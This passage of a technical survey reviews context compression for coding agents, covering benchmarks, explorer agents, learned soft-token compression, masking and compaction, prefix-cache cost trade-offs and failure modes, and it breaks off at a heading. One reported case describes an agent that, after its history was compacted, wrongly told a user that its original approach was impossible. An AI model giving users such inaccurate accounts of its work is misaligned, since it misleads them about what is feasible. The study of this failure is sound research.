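The main test used SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the files that needed changing, either in full or condensed to 27.8% of their length on average, and wrote a diff in one reply. It resolved 122 of the 300 issues with the full files and 109 with the condensed ones. Thirty issues were resolved only with the full files and 17 only with the condensed ones. This difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079), but Shi and Chen point out that this does not prove compression is harmless. The best estimate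 from these figures is that condensing the files loses about one fix in nine.

Part of the loss comes from patches that could not be applied, 16 with compression and 5 without. The compressor sometimes joins a multi-line signature onto one line, so the model quotes text that isn't in the file. If the 11 extra patches had applied and succeeded at the usual rate, they would have fixed about four more issues, so most of the 13-issue gap has some other cause.

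This test was harder than SWEzze's because Paritok-4B condensed the code that the model had to edit, and there were no irrelevant files to remove. In normal use, an agent can ask for the original of any condensed segment, but the single-reply test did not allow this.

Shi and Chen also compared their model with two general models used as compressors. In this comparison, they supplied the files without line numbers, a format that Paritok-4B had not seen in training.

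| Compressor | Share of tokens kept | Fixes, relative to full files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.2% | 85.6% |
| Paritok-4B | 25.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in length are far more certain than the differences in the number of issues fixed, which rest on one attempt at each of 300 issues. GPT-5 also makes little sense as a compressor at August 2026 list prices, because condensing a million tokens would cost $7.44 and save $1.14 in input for a model that costs $3 per million input tokens. Paritok-4B runs on the user's own hardware and would save $2.23 per million tokens before hardware costs. These figures ignore prefix caching. If the agent would have reread cached text at a tenth of the normal price, condensing a million tokens could save only about 22 cents.

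### Explorers that return line numbers

Yang and colleagues found that a list of locations helped an agent choose its next command about as well as the code did. An explorer agent builds on this idea by searching the repository in a separate conversation and giving the main agent only a list of places to read.

In *FastContext*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such an explorer for mini-SWE-agent. The main agent sends it a question in plain language. The explorer can search and read files but not edit them, and it often runs several searches at once. It returns a list of line ranges such as `match/storage/s3_storage.rb:97-116`, some with a short note, and the main agent then reads those lines itself. Replacing code with pointers loses no exact text, because each pointer leads to the original code, and whatever else the explorer opened stays out of the main agent's prompt.

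The smallest explorer has 4 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,954 examples of exploration by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then practised on 400 issues with known fixes, with a reward of

$$R = F_1(P_f, G_f) + F_1(P_l, G_l) + r_{\text{parallel}} - r_{\text{format}}$$

$P_f$ and $P_l$ are the files and lines that the explorer lists, and $G_f$ and $G_l$ are those that the true fix changes. The last two terms reward running several searches at once and penalise badly formed or overlong lists. $F_1$ combines precision and recall:

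$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the true fix changes 10 lines and the explorer lists 40 lines that include all of them. Recall is 1, precision is 0.25, and $F_1$ is 0.4. Listing only the 10 lines would score 1, so the reward favours short lists. A drawback is that the reward treats a fix ingredient as a mistake if the patch uses it but does not change it, as with a type definition.

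The table compares runs with and without the 4-billion-parameter explorer on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 issues in various programming languages, and on 200 harder issues from SWE-bench Pro. The token counts are averages per issue for the main agent only.

| Main model and benchmark | Resolved alone | Resolved with explorer | Tokens alone | Tokens with explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Multilingual | 71.7% | 74.7% | 457,000 | 338,000 |
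| GPT-5.4, Pro | 46.0% | 48.5% | 818,000 | 701,000 |
| GLM-5.1, Multilingual | 72.3% | 73.7% | 2,514,000 | 1,971,000 |
| GLM-5.1, Pro | 17.5% | 22.5% | 2,692,000 | 2,210,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6, Multilingual | 76.3% | 78.3% | 1,553,000 | 1,384,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6, Pro | 31.0% | 33.5% | 2,383,000 | 2,158,000 |

Each gain is only four to ten issues and could be chance by itself, but all six differences are in the same direction. On SWE-QA, the question-answering benchmark, scores rose by up to one point while the main agent used 25–50% fewer tokens. The study's headline figures, a 5.5-point gain and a 60% reduction in tokens, come from runs in which GPT-5.4 acted as its own explorer.

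It is unclear how much of GPT-5.4's token saving on repair tasks came from the explorer, because the prompt for those runs also included instructions to read at most 80 lines at a time and never reread a passage. Zhang and colleagues do not print the prompt for the runs without the explorer, so those runs may not have had the same instructions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 called the explorer only 162 times in 300 tasks, so at least 138 tasks did not use it. The savings of 9–22% for GLM and Kimi are better evidence of the explorer's effect, because their prompts contain no such reading rules.

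The explorer's own reading used 22.6 million tokens in the GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, or about 139,000 per call. Including these tokens reduces the total token saving from 26% to roughly 10%. The cost fell by a larger percentage, from $282 to an estimated $213 for all 300 tasks, because most of the reading moved to a cheaper model.

Two cases show how the quality of the list can affect the agent's work. In an issue from fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps, the program crashed when it treated a storage directory as a file. The explorer returned three line ranges, one of which contained the faulty loop. GPT-5.4 fixed the bug using 303,000 tokens, whereas without the explorer it used 561,000 and failed. In an issue from Hugo, a website generator, the explorer returned a broad list with many irrelevant paths. The agent did its own search instead of relying on the list, so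 its token use rose from 2.0 million to 3.6 million, though it fixed the bug.

On SWE-bench Verified, the trained explorer's lists included, on average, 68% of the functions that the true fix changed, and only 33% of the functions they listed were changed by the fix. An agent that relied entirely on the list would often miss relevant code. The study may be difficult to repeat because Microsoft's original weights and code are no longer online, according to *FastContext 1.0 4B SFT*, a Hugging Face page that hosts a user's copy of one of the models.

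### Anchored Context Distillation: observations as vectors

A language model converts each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Researchers can train a second model, an encoder, to produce vectors that each stand for a longer stretch of text. These vectors, called soft tokens, replace the text in the prompt. A person can't read them because they don't correspond to any words.

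Zou, Wang and Hao (2026), in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, use soft tokens for a coding agent's older observations, with about one vector for every 16 tokens of text. The bug report and the agent's own messages stay as text, and so do the most recent observations, because the agent may need to quote them in an edit. If $o_i$ is the *i*-th of *m* observations and $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, the prompt contains

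$$r_K(o_i) = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{if } i > m - K \\ \mathcal{E}(o_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the main tests *K* is 3, so the agent sees the last three observations as text.

An ordinary model can't make sense of these vectors, so the researchers trained it to use them, with a method they call Anchored Context Distillation. Leaving out one small term, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X \mid \hat{C})\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X \mid C)\big)$$

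Here *C* is the conversation as text, $\hat{C}$ is the same conversation with its observations as vectors, and *X* is what the agent writes next. The original model is $p_0$ and the model in training is $p_\theta$. The first part trains the model to respond to the vectors as the original model would respond to the text. The second part, the anchor, keeps its behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. (The omitted term makes the model copy exact strings out of the vectors and covers about 3% of the training targets.)

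This method combines the two meanings of context distillation, since the encoder condenses what the agent has read and the training changes the model's weights. The first part of the loss is nearly the same as the one Askell and colleagues used, but their model received nothing in place of the prompt, while this one receives a condensed version. This difference makes the older technique practical for retrieved code, because the model learns how to read the vectors rather than the contents of a particular project, so one round of training can serve new issues.

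### Results with full and limited context windows

Zou and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and SWE-Master-4B, in OpenHands on 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Master-4B is a version of Qwen3-4B trained further on software tasks.

| Model and form of older observations | Qwen3-4B, resolved | Qwen3-4B, tokens per call | SWE-Master-4B, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full text | 14.5% | 43,600 | 27.5% |
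| Adapted model, full text | 13.2% | 50,900 | 24.3% |
| Adapted model, vectors | 12.1% | 24,800 | 21.8% |
| Original model, masking | 12.2% | 20,100 | 17.6% |
| Original model, SWE-Pruner | 13.4% | 29,100 | 24.0% |
| Original model, LongCodeZip | 14.2% | 38,300 | 24.0% |

The vectors cut the tokens per call by 43% for Qwen3-4B and 57% for SWE-Master-4B, but both models resolved fewer issues. For SWE-Master-4B, more than half of the loss also appeared when the adapted model was given the full text, so the anchor did not fully preserve the model's original ability. The vectors did clearly better than masking for this model, which suggests they carry useful information, but masking worked just as well for Qwen3-4B. SWE-Pruner and LongCodeZip, which select original text, resolved more issues than the vectors did for both models, though they kept more tokens and had only one run each.

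Learned vectors shortened the prompts but did not always reduce total input by much. Qwen3-4B made 61 calls per issue instead of 38, so its total input fell by only 8%. SWE-Master-4B made about as many calls as before, and its total input fell by 59%.

The researchers then limited the context window on 199 of the issues, testing only Qwen3-4B. When a run reached the limit, the scaffold stopped it and graded the patch as it stood.

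| Model and form of older observations | Resolved, full window (average) | Resolved, 64K limit | Resolved, 32K limit | Runs stopped at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full text | 34.3 | 36 | 31 | 74 |
| Adapted model, full text | 31.0 | 31 | 22 | 57 |
| Adapted model, vectors | 27.5 | 31 | 42 | 36 |
| Original model, masking | 27.7 | 33 | 26 | 23 |

At 32K, the vectors did significantly better than full text in the adapted model (p = 0.0002) and than masking (p = 0.0025). The result was borderline (p = 0.052) against the original model, which is the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to use the method.

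The figure of 42 is also suspiciously high. The same agent resolved 27.5 of these issues on average with the full window and 31 at 64K. A limit that only stops runs early should not produce more fixes, and only one of the 42 came from a run that reached the limit. Luck or some other difference between the runs must have contributed, and Zou and colleagues ran each limit only once. This experiment probably overstates the benefit of condensing, though it makes sense that condensing helps most when the full text doesn't fit.

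The speed gain depends on the baseline. On one GPU, the agent with vectors completed 63.4 issues per hour, 1.9 times as many as the adapted model with full text. That was only 9% more than the original model, which completed 58.1 without any of this training. An agent that used masking instead completed 64.7 without an encoder.

### Better recall without more solved tasks

The vectors preserve exact text poorly. Zou and colleagues collected 358 strings that agents had quoted from earlier observations and tested whether an existing model for reading soft tokens could reproduce them. It reproduced 15.1% exactly at 16 tokens per vector, and only 20.4% at 4. Agents therefore need recent observations kept as text. Qwen3-4B resolved 37 of the 499 issues when no observations were kept as text, compared with 68 in a run that kept the last three. Without that text, its agents kept working, but they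 guessed at the text they wanted to replace, and reopening a file only gave them more vectors.

Better recall did not lead to more resolved issues. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-30B, in both parts of the loss, and another to imitate the original Qwen3-4B. The version that imitated Qwen3-30B reproduced 35 of 96 test strings exactly, compared with 26 for the self-trained version, but it resolved only 4 of 20 issues, compared with 10. In a test on 199 issues, with fewer trainable weights, the version that imitated Qwen3-30B resolved 14 and the self-trained version 29. They got stuck in a loop in 141 and 50 runs, respectively.

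The likely reason is that imitating another model disrupted the way the agent uses its tools. In an early experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories instead of the original model's predictions. It recalled more strings (28 instead of 22) but edited no files in eight tasks, while the full method solved five of them. These samples are small, but they suggest that the amount of text a model can recover from a compressor's output is a poor measure of how well the compressor works.

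## Trimming what the agent has already read, and what it costs

An agent's old observations stay in its prompt long after it has used them. Most coding agents handle them with simpler methods than learned vectors. Masking replaces an old observation with a short placeholder, and compaction replaces a whole stretch of the conversation with a summary or a shortened copy. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a model summarise the conversation when it reaches a set number of tokens, and that only Gemini CLI checks the summary.

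Masking and compaction both change text that the provider has already processed, which can make a shorter prompt more expensive than a longer one.

### Masking against summaries

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summarisation in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In their preliminary runs, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so masking could remove most of the text without changing the agent's reasoning. With masking, the agent saw only its latest ten observations in full. With summarisation, the scaffold waited for 31 turns to build up, then had a model condense the oldest 21 together with any earlier summary, and kept the last ten unchanged. The table shows the resolve rate and the average cost per issue.

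| Model | No trimming | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

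Masking did about as well as summaries in four of the five set-ups and clearly better in the fifth, and it usually cost slightly less. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither method significantly reduced the resolve rate, but their table marks both drops as significant for Gemini with reasoning. In that set-up, the agent resolved 20 fewer issues with masking and 45 fewer with summaries.

They also conclude that beyond some point more context becomes a liability, but the evidence is thin. Masking raised the resolve rate by 1.4 to 2.8 points in three set-ups, with margins of error of about four points, and lowered it in the other two.

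Summaries sometimes made runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with neither. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide the signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop. With Qwen3-32B, however, masking rather than summarizing lengthened the runs, by 13%.

The right number of observations to keep depends on the scaffold. In OpenHands, keeping ten worked badly, and masking matched summaries only when the agent kept 58. Lindenbauer and colleagues think this is because OpenHands leaves failed retries in the conversation, which use up places in the window. They also tried masking first and summarising only very long runs. On 50 issues, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

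### CliffCompaction: cutting without rewriting

A scaffold that summarises repeatedly ends up summarising its own summaries, so omissions and errors can build up. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, avoid this by never rewording anything. The prompt grows untouched until it reaches a token limit, and then a program applies fixed rules:

- It keeps the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns unchanged.
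- It drops command outputs longer than 500 characters and keeps shorter ones.
- It cuts each older command to a short signature, such as its first 150 characters.
- It cuts each older passage of reasoning to 300 characters.
- It drops whatever remained from the previous compaction.

Each compaction applies the rules only to the conversation since the last compaction. The next prompt starts with just what the rules keep, without the result of the previous compaction. The agent therefore loses all direct record of its early work after two compactions. It can often recover a dropped file by repeating the command in the signature.

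On SWE-bench Verified, moderate limits lost few fixes. These are average results in mini-SWE-agent.

| Prompt limit | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9%, $0.19 | 71.4%, $0.25 |
| 32,000 tokens | 73.3%, $0.18 | 68.8%, $0.20 |
| 16,000 tokens | 71.9%, $0.17 | 69.3%, $0.15 |
| 8,000 tokens | 67.6%, $0.18 | 65.1%, $0.13 |

Trimming saved very little money with Kimi. The costs in the table assume perfect caching, but what providers actually charged was unchanged at 32,000 tokens, 8% lower at 16,000 and 1% higher at 8,000.

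Savings were larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With a 16,000-token limit, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of them at $0.19 each. It solved 59.2% at $0.40 without compaction, and 55.5% at $0.26 with the scaffold's own summaries.

Compaction helped most on KernelBench, where an agent repeatedly tries to speed up a GPU program and a run can exceed a million tokens. Without compaction, Kimi K2.7 typically filled its context window after about 99 of the 200 allowed steps, and its programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the baseline. With compaction, it could use all 200 steps, and its programs ran 2.23 times as fast as the baseline. This gain comes largely from the extra steps, so it is not evidence that a long prompt confuses the agent.

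Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often agents reopened files they had already read. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.7 did so 10.9 times per issue with its full history. CliffCompaction added 5.0 re-reads per issue, while summaries added only 2.4. Agents with summaries also opened fewer new files. Nguyen and colleagues argue that agents return to the source when they see an obvious gap but accept a plausible paraphrase. The resolve rate was higher with CliffCompaction (71.3%) than with summaries (70.3%), but a one-point gap is weak support for this explanation. If it is right, a low number of re-reads can mean that the agent is relying on a paraphrase when it should check the source.

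### AutoCompact: teaching the agent when to compact

A token limit can interrupt an agent in the middle of an investigation. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to choose when to summarize its history, for instance after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts editing. When the agent issues a `compact()` command, it writes a summary of what it has established, the state of the code and what remains to be done. The summary replaces the earlier history, while the original task stays in the prompt.

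The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the command even when the prompt explained it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, monitor its work and correct three kinds of mistakes: compacting at the wrong time, leaving important facts out of a summary, and ignoring the summary afterwards. The agent continued from each corrected step, so the training examples also showed what to do after compacting. They trained the base model on 1,052 such trajectories, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only if the final patch passed the tests.

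| Method | Prompt limit | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 256,000 | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Compaction at a fixed limit | 16,000 | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| Written rules on when to compact | 256,000 | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoCompact, corrected examples only | 256,000 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, with reinforcement learning | 256,000 | 39.6% | 24.5% |

Most of the 9.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified probably comes from training the agent to code better. To test this, the researchers ran the fully trained model again and ignored its requests to compact. With a budget of $0.10 per issue, following the requests gave an advantage of 19.9%, apparently in percentage points. At $4.00 the advantage was only 1.9%. Compaction therefore helps a lot on a small budget, but accounts for at most about two of the nine points on a large one. Its share may be even smaller,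 because the model was trained with compaction and might do better with its full history if it had been trained that way. The study did not include a run with the same reinforcement learning but no compaction.

The row with written rules is a better test of whether old text does harm, because that method involves no training and the full history would have fitted in the window. The method gained 1.3 points, or between six and seven issues.

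Reinforcement learning seemed to improve the summaries. The share without a concrete next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%, according to a keyword check. In one Django issue, the agent trained only on corrected examples noted an unresolved syntax error in its summary but still proposed to finish, and its patch failed with a syntax error.

### Why a shorter prompt can cost more

Prefix caching lets a provider reuse the computation for one prompt on the next request. The stored result for each token depends on every token before it, so the provider can reuse results only up to the first change in the prompt. This suits an agent that only adds to the end of its conversation. If the agent deletes an observation from the middle, the provider must process everything after it again.

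Yang and colleagues, whose experiments with added code appeared earlier, write the cost of a run as

$$\text{cost}(c, p) = U + cC + pO$$

where *U* is the number of uncached input tokens over all requests, *C* the number of cached input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens. Both prices are multiples of the price of uncached input: *c* applies to cached input and *p* to output. In the price lists they cite, *c* lies between 0.025 and 0.1. Cached text also makes up nearly all the input: in a collection of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions, the share was 95.6%.

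Removing text from the conversation saves money when

$$R\,c\,B > (1 - c)\,S$$

Here *B* is the number of tokens removed, *S* the number of tokens that follow them in the prompt, and *R* the number of requests still to come. The left side is the saving from not being charged the cached price for the removed text on each later request. The right side is the extra cost of the text after the cut, which is charged once at the full price instead of at *c* per token.

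Suppose the scaffold deletes an output of 1,000 tokens with 5,000 tokens after it, and cached input costs a tenth of the full price. Each later request saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units, where a unit is the price of one uncached token. The penalty is 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 units, so the deletion breaks even after 45 requests. If ten requests remain, it saves 1,000 units, for a net loss of 3,500. If cached input cost 0.025 of the full price, breaking even would take 195 requests. With no discount (*c* = 1), there is no penalty and any deletion saves money.

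Under this rule, masking one observation at a time is expensive. When an agent keeps its latest ten observations, each newly masked one has at least ten others after it. If all are the same length, *S* is at least 10*B*. If cached tokens are also billed at a tenth of the normal price, more than 90 requests must remain for the masking to save money, whereas the Django run described at the start took 42 steps in total.

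CliffCompaction does better by this rule because it rarely trims the prompt and removes most of it when it does. Its savings still depend on the price of cached input. On Terminal-Bench, where cached input cost about 19% of the full price, it cut GLM 5.1's cost per task by 51%, from $0.548 to $0.268. It saved $0.34 on cached text and added $0.06 in other costs. With cached input at 10% of the full price, the same runs would have saved about 35%, and at 2.5% they would have cost about 8% more than without compaction.

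### Removing old observations at different cache prices

Yang and colleagues tested five ways of trimming in mini-SWE-agent on 201 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

- Rolling masking keeps the latest ten observations and masks one more at every step.
- Batched masking waits for twenty unmasked observations, then masks the oldest ten together.
- Break-even masking masks everything older than the latest ten whenever the inequality above predicts a saving.
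- Summarisation follows the design in *The Complexity Trap*.
- Reflection has a model rewrite individual outputs to remove waste.

The table shows the change in cost compared with no trimming, with output tokens at four times the price of uncached input.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, *c* = 0.1 / *c* = 1 | Qwen3-Coder-30B, *c* = 0.1 / *c* = 1 | Qwen3.8-27B, *c* = 0.1 / *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116% / −19% | +87% / −25% | +76% / −24% |
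| Batched masking | +5% / −22% | +12% / −4% | −14% / −33% |
| Break-even masking | +3% / −26% | +2% / −21% | +7% / −21% |
| Summarisation | +22% / −14% | +28% / +3% | −19% / −53% |
| Reflection | +36% / +4% | +31% / +7% | +29% / +2% |

Rolling masking halved costs in *The Complexity Trap*. Yang and colleagues tested it in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and found that it raised cost by 101% when cached text was billed at a tenth of the normal price and lowered it by 29% when cached text had no discount. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two studies applied different discounts to cached text, although their models and run lengths also differed. Two other studies also found that trimming can raise cost. Nguyen and colleagues found that dropping the oldest turns at nearly every step cost 7–9% more than keeping the full history. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) reports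 that masking and a combination of pruning and summaries both reduced token use but raised cost when cached text was billed at a tenth of the normal price.

Trimming had no detectable effect on the resolve rate for Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3-Coder. Summarisation lowered the rate by 7.8 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the only model for which it was the cheapest option at both prices. Each method was run only once per issue, but if the drop is real, a 19% saving does not justify it.

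Part of the extra cost comes from how agents react to masking. To separate this from the cost of breaking the cache, Yang and colleagues took the recorded runs without masking and recalculated each bill as if the scaffold had masked old observations and the agent had issued the same commands. For Qwen3.6-27B, the cache accounted for 90 of the 116 percentage points that rolling masking added. In SWE-agent, break-even masking would have cut the bill by 15% if the agent had behaved the same way, but average run length grew from 92 to 116 steps and the bill rose by 9.6%. In mini-SWE-agent, the extra commands were reads and searches, not edits, which suggests that the agent was recovering text it had lost.

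GLM-4.7-Flash was the main exception. Its runs averaged 171 steps, so each removal had many later requests over which to recover its cost. On 115 issues, with cached tokens priced at a tenth of the normal rate, break-even masking cost 12.7% less than no masking and raised the resolve rate by 7.8 points, or about nine issues. Masking also reduced the number of runs that ended because they filled the context window from 21 to between four and six, so much of the improvement came from letting runs finish. Even with such long runs, rolling masking still cost 38% more than no masking.

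A placeholder can also carry some information. Yang and colleagues replaced old outputs with short digests of definition lines, search hits, file paths and test results, which a program extracted without using a model. For GLM on 78 further issues, this cost 16.6% less than no trimming when cached tokens were priced at a tenth of the normal input rate, but 7.2% more when they were priced at a fortieth. For Qwen3.6-27B, it cost 4.3% more even when cached tokens were priced at a tenth. One version let the agent retrieve any original output with a `recall` command, but the agent never used it in 156 runs.

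Yang and colleagues compared 33 combinations, across all the models and scaffolds, with no trimming. None was reliably cheaper throughout a range of current prices, with cached input at 2.5% to 10% of the full input price and output at four to six times the full input price. All the models were open models running on the researchers' own servers, and the costs are calculated from token counts, not taken from provider bills.

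### Shortening each output as it arrives

Context distillation avoids the cache penalty if it shortens an observation before the model first reads it, because nothing already in the prompt changes. In the example above, cutting 1,000 tokens on arrival would save 1,000 units on the first request and 100 on each later one, or 2,000 units after ten later requests. But if the missing text makes the agent take one more step with a 20,000-token prompt, rereading that prompt from the cache at a tenth of the normal price costs 2,000 units, which cancels the saving even before counting the agent's output.

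Yang and colleagues' closest test of this kind used a very crude compressor. When an output exceeded 2,000 characters, the scaffold kept the first 1,400 and the last 400 and added a note about the cut. In two runs on each of 178 Django and SymPy issues, this happened 9.5 times per run on average.

| | Commands per run | Cost, *c* = 0.1 | Cost, *c* = 1 | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outputs | 51.9 | – | – | 63.2% |
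| Truncated outputs | 60.1 | +3.6% | +5.6% | 61.2% |

The cache stayed intact, but the agent needed eight more commands and cost slightly more to run, even with no cache discount. SWE-Pruner also shortens outputs as they arrive, but its developers reported 18% fewer rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26% fewer with GLM-4.6.

No experiment explains the difference, but several reasons are plausible. Truncation always discards the middle of a long output, regardless of what the agent is looking for, while SWE-Pruner keeps the lines that match the agent's question. When it selects well, the agent may avoid a second look that truncation would have forced. SWE-Pruner's prompt, which may discourage testing, could also have shortened its runs. The models differed as well, and the agents in the truncation experiment could run the project's tests.

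Longer runs may have causes other than lost information. In another pilot, Yang and colleagues shortened a new output only where it repeated at least six lines still visible earlier in the prompt, and pointed the agent to the earlier copy. No information was lost, but the average run grew from 92.1 to 98.1 commands and cost rose by 4.0%. With one run on each of 115 issues, the increase could be chance, or agents may find it harder to use a reference than a fresh copy of the text.

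Removing tokens may also fail to lower the bill from a commercial provider. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran Claude Code 2,908 times on 103 tasks, with and without tools that condense command output. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the command-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Some agents made up for the missing text with further searches, tests or turns. The possible savings were also small, because the researchers estimated that command outputs accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, compared with 74.7% for the system prompt and tool definitions. These runs averaged only about 4.5 turns. Outputs should make up a larger share of the cost in a run of fifty steps, so the result applies best to short tasks.

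Chen and Shi (2026), in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about their own product, which uses the Paritok-4B compressor. In one coding task, condensing file reads shortened the prompt by about 1,600 to 2,100 tokens at the turns they compared, nearly all of them billed at the cached price. Over five consecutive questions in one session, the saving accumulated to 22.2% of input tokens. But the number of turns affected the bill more. In one comparison, the run with condensed files took 18 turns and cost $0.638, while the run with full files took 7 and cost $0.230. In another, the condensed run took 10 turns and cost $0.268, while the full one took 16 and cost $0.469.

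## How condensing fails, and how far the measured gains can be trusted

With condensed code, a model sometimes fails to fix an issue that it fixed with all the retrieved code. To find out why, Jia and colleagues sampled 30 such failures by GPT-5.2 and examined them by hand.

| Cause of the failure | Issues |
|---|---|
| Pruning broke the syntax of the code | 17 |
| The compressor confused similar segments | 8 |
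| The compressor kept misleading code | 5 |

The counts don't show which compressor caused each failure. SWEzze removes only whole units of code, so most of the 17 syntax failures probably come from tools that delete single tokens or lines. The other two causes matter more for a compressor that cuts at the boundaries of functions and blocks.

The compressors often confused segments in projects where one function overrides another, or where several implementations share a signature and have similar bodies. Small differences between such segments can change what the program does. If a compressor keeps the wrong version, the model gets code that parses and looks relevant but behaves differently from the code that runs.

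Misleading code can do harm, as in one of the issues, which required setting the `maxlength` attribute on a username field. GPT-5.2 fixed it with the full context, with SWEzze's selection, and with no supporting code at all. It failed with LongCodeZip and SWE-Pruner, which removed most of the surrounding code but kept the function `widget_attrs`. That function checks that a form field is not hidden, and one of its branches sets a maximum length. With little other context, the model added the same check to its patch, where it did not belong, and the tests failed. Because the model succeeded with no supporting code, the failure must have come from the function that was kept, not from the code that was removed.

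### Judging relevance before the fix is known

Like a retriever, a compressor has to judge which code is relevant before anyone knows the fix. Identifying exactly the code a fix needs would mean working out most of the fix first. The bug report is a poor guide because the needed code may look nothing like it, as in the Matplotlib bug. SWE-Pruner lets the agent ask a question with each read, but the agent can only ask about what it already suspects.

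Compacting an agent's history presents the same difficulty. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold commits to a shorter version before the next query arrives, so what it keeps can't depend on that query. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) describe a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later, and they studied a case where that prediction was wrong.

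In that case, a user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, found that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. Its context window filled before it had written any code. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan.

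| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC, which keeps all messages and drops command outputs and reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which keeps a short digest and the latest stretch | 12 of 35 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

In every run, the agent could have recovered any essential fact by rereading the relevant source files, but it often no longer knew that it had already settled the question. In a second test with GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of TC kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while summaries kept it in none. All of those summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy. This is only one case, and TC is the researchers' own tool, but the differences are too large to be chance.

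### Markers, bypasses and recall

The simplest safeguard against such losses is a marker in place of the removed code, such as `# ... 12 lines omitted`. It gives the number of missing lines but not their contents, and a model that must answer in one pass cannot retrieve them. The closest test of whether such notices help an agent is another experiment by Woolford and Suzuki, who removed the text that told the agent what TC had dropped, how far to trust the rest and where to find the original. The agent kept its plan in 20 of 35 runs without this text and in 24 with it (p = 0.18). The experiment could have detected only a large effect, so the notices may help moderately or not at all.

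Another safeguard is to let the agent bypass the compressor, as SWE-Pruner does when the agent reads text without including a question. This works only if the agent expects, before seeing any of the text, that it will need all of it.

A recall tool lets the agent retrieve the original text after condensing. In Chen and Shi's tests of their own product, agents used the tool when they needed it. For a change such as setting `max_retries=-1`, the condensed text still contained the exact value, and the agent recalled nothing. For a precise replacement of several lines, where the compressor had joined a signature onto one line, the agent consistently recalled the original twice. Without the tool, the agent tried to piece the text together with searches and repeated reads, which took 46 turns and cost 3.2 times as much. That is well beyond the 7 to 18 turns Chen and Shi saw from ordinary variation,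 though they report few runs.

The agents that ignored Yang and colleagues' `recall` command needed it less, because they could recover most of the lost content by repeating an ordinary command. Qwen3.6-27B re-fetched masked content 2.0 more times per run with rolling masking than without masking, and 1.2 more times with break-even masking. A dedicated recall tool probably matters most when rereading a file only returns another condensed version.

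Recalling the original text can also help when the condensed text consists of learned vectors. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes a model that reads text at a compression ratio of 16 and can expand any segment into the original. Expanding segments substantially improved its scores on tests of finding facts in long texts, a much simpler task than fixing a bug.

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) points out that when an agent successfully recovers information it once had, the resolve rate doesn't show the extra steps this took. A recall tool wouldn't reliably prevent a failure like the `maxlength` one, because the agent may have no reason to suspect that the code in front of it is misleading.

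### How much identical runs differ

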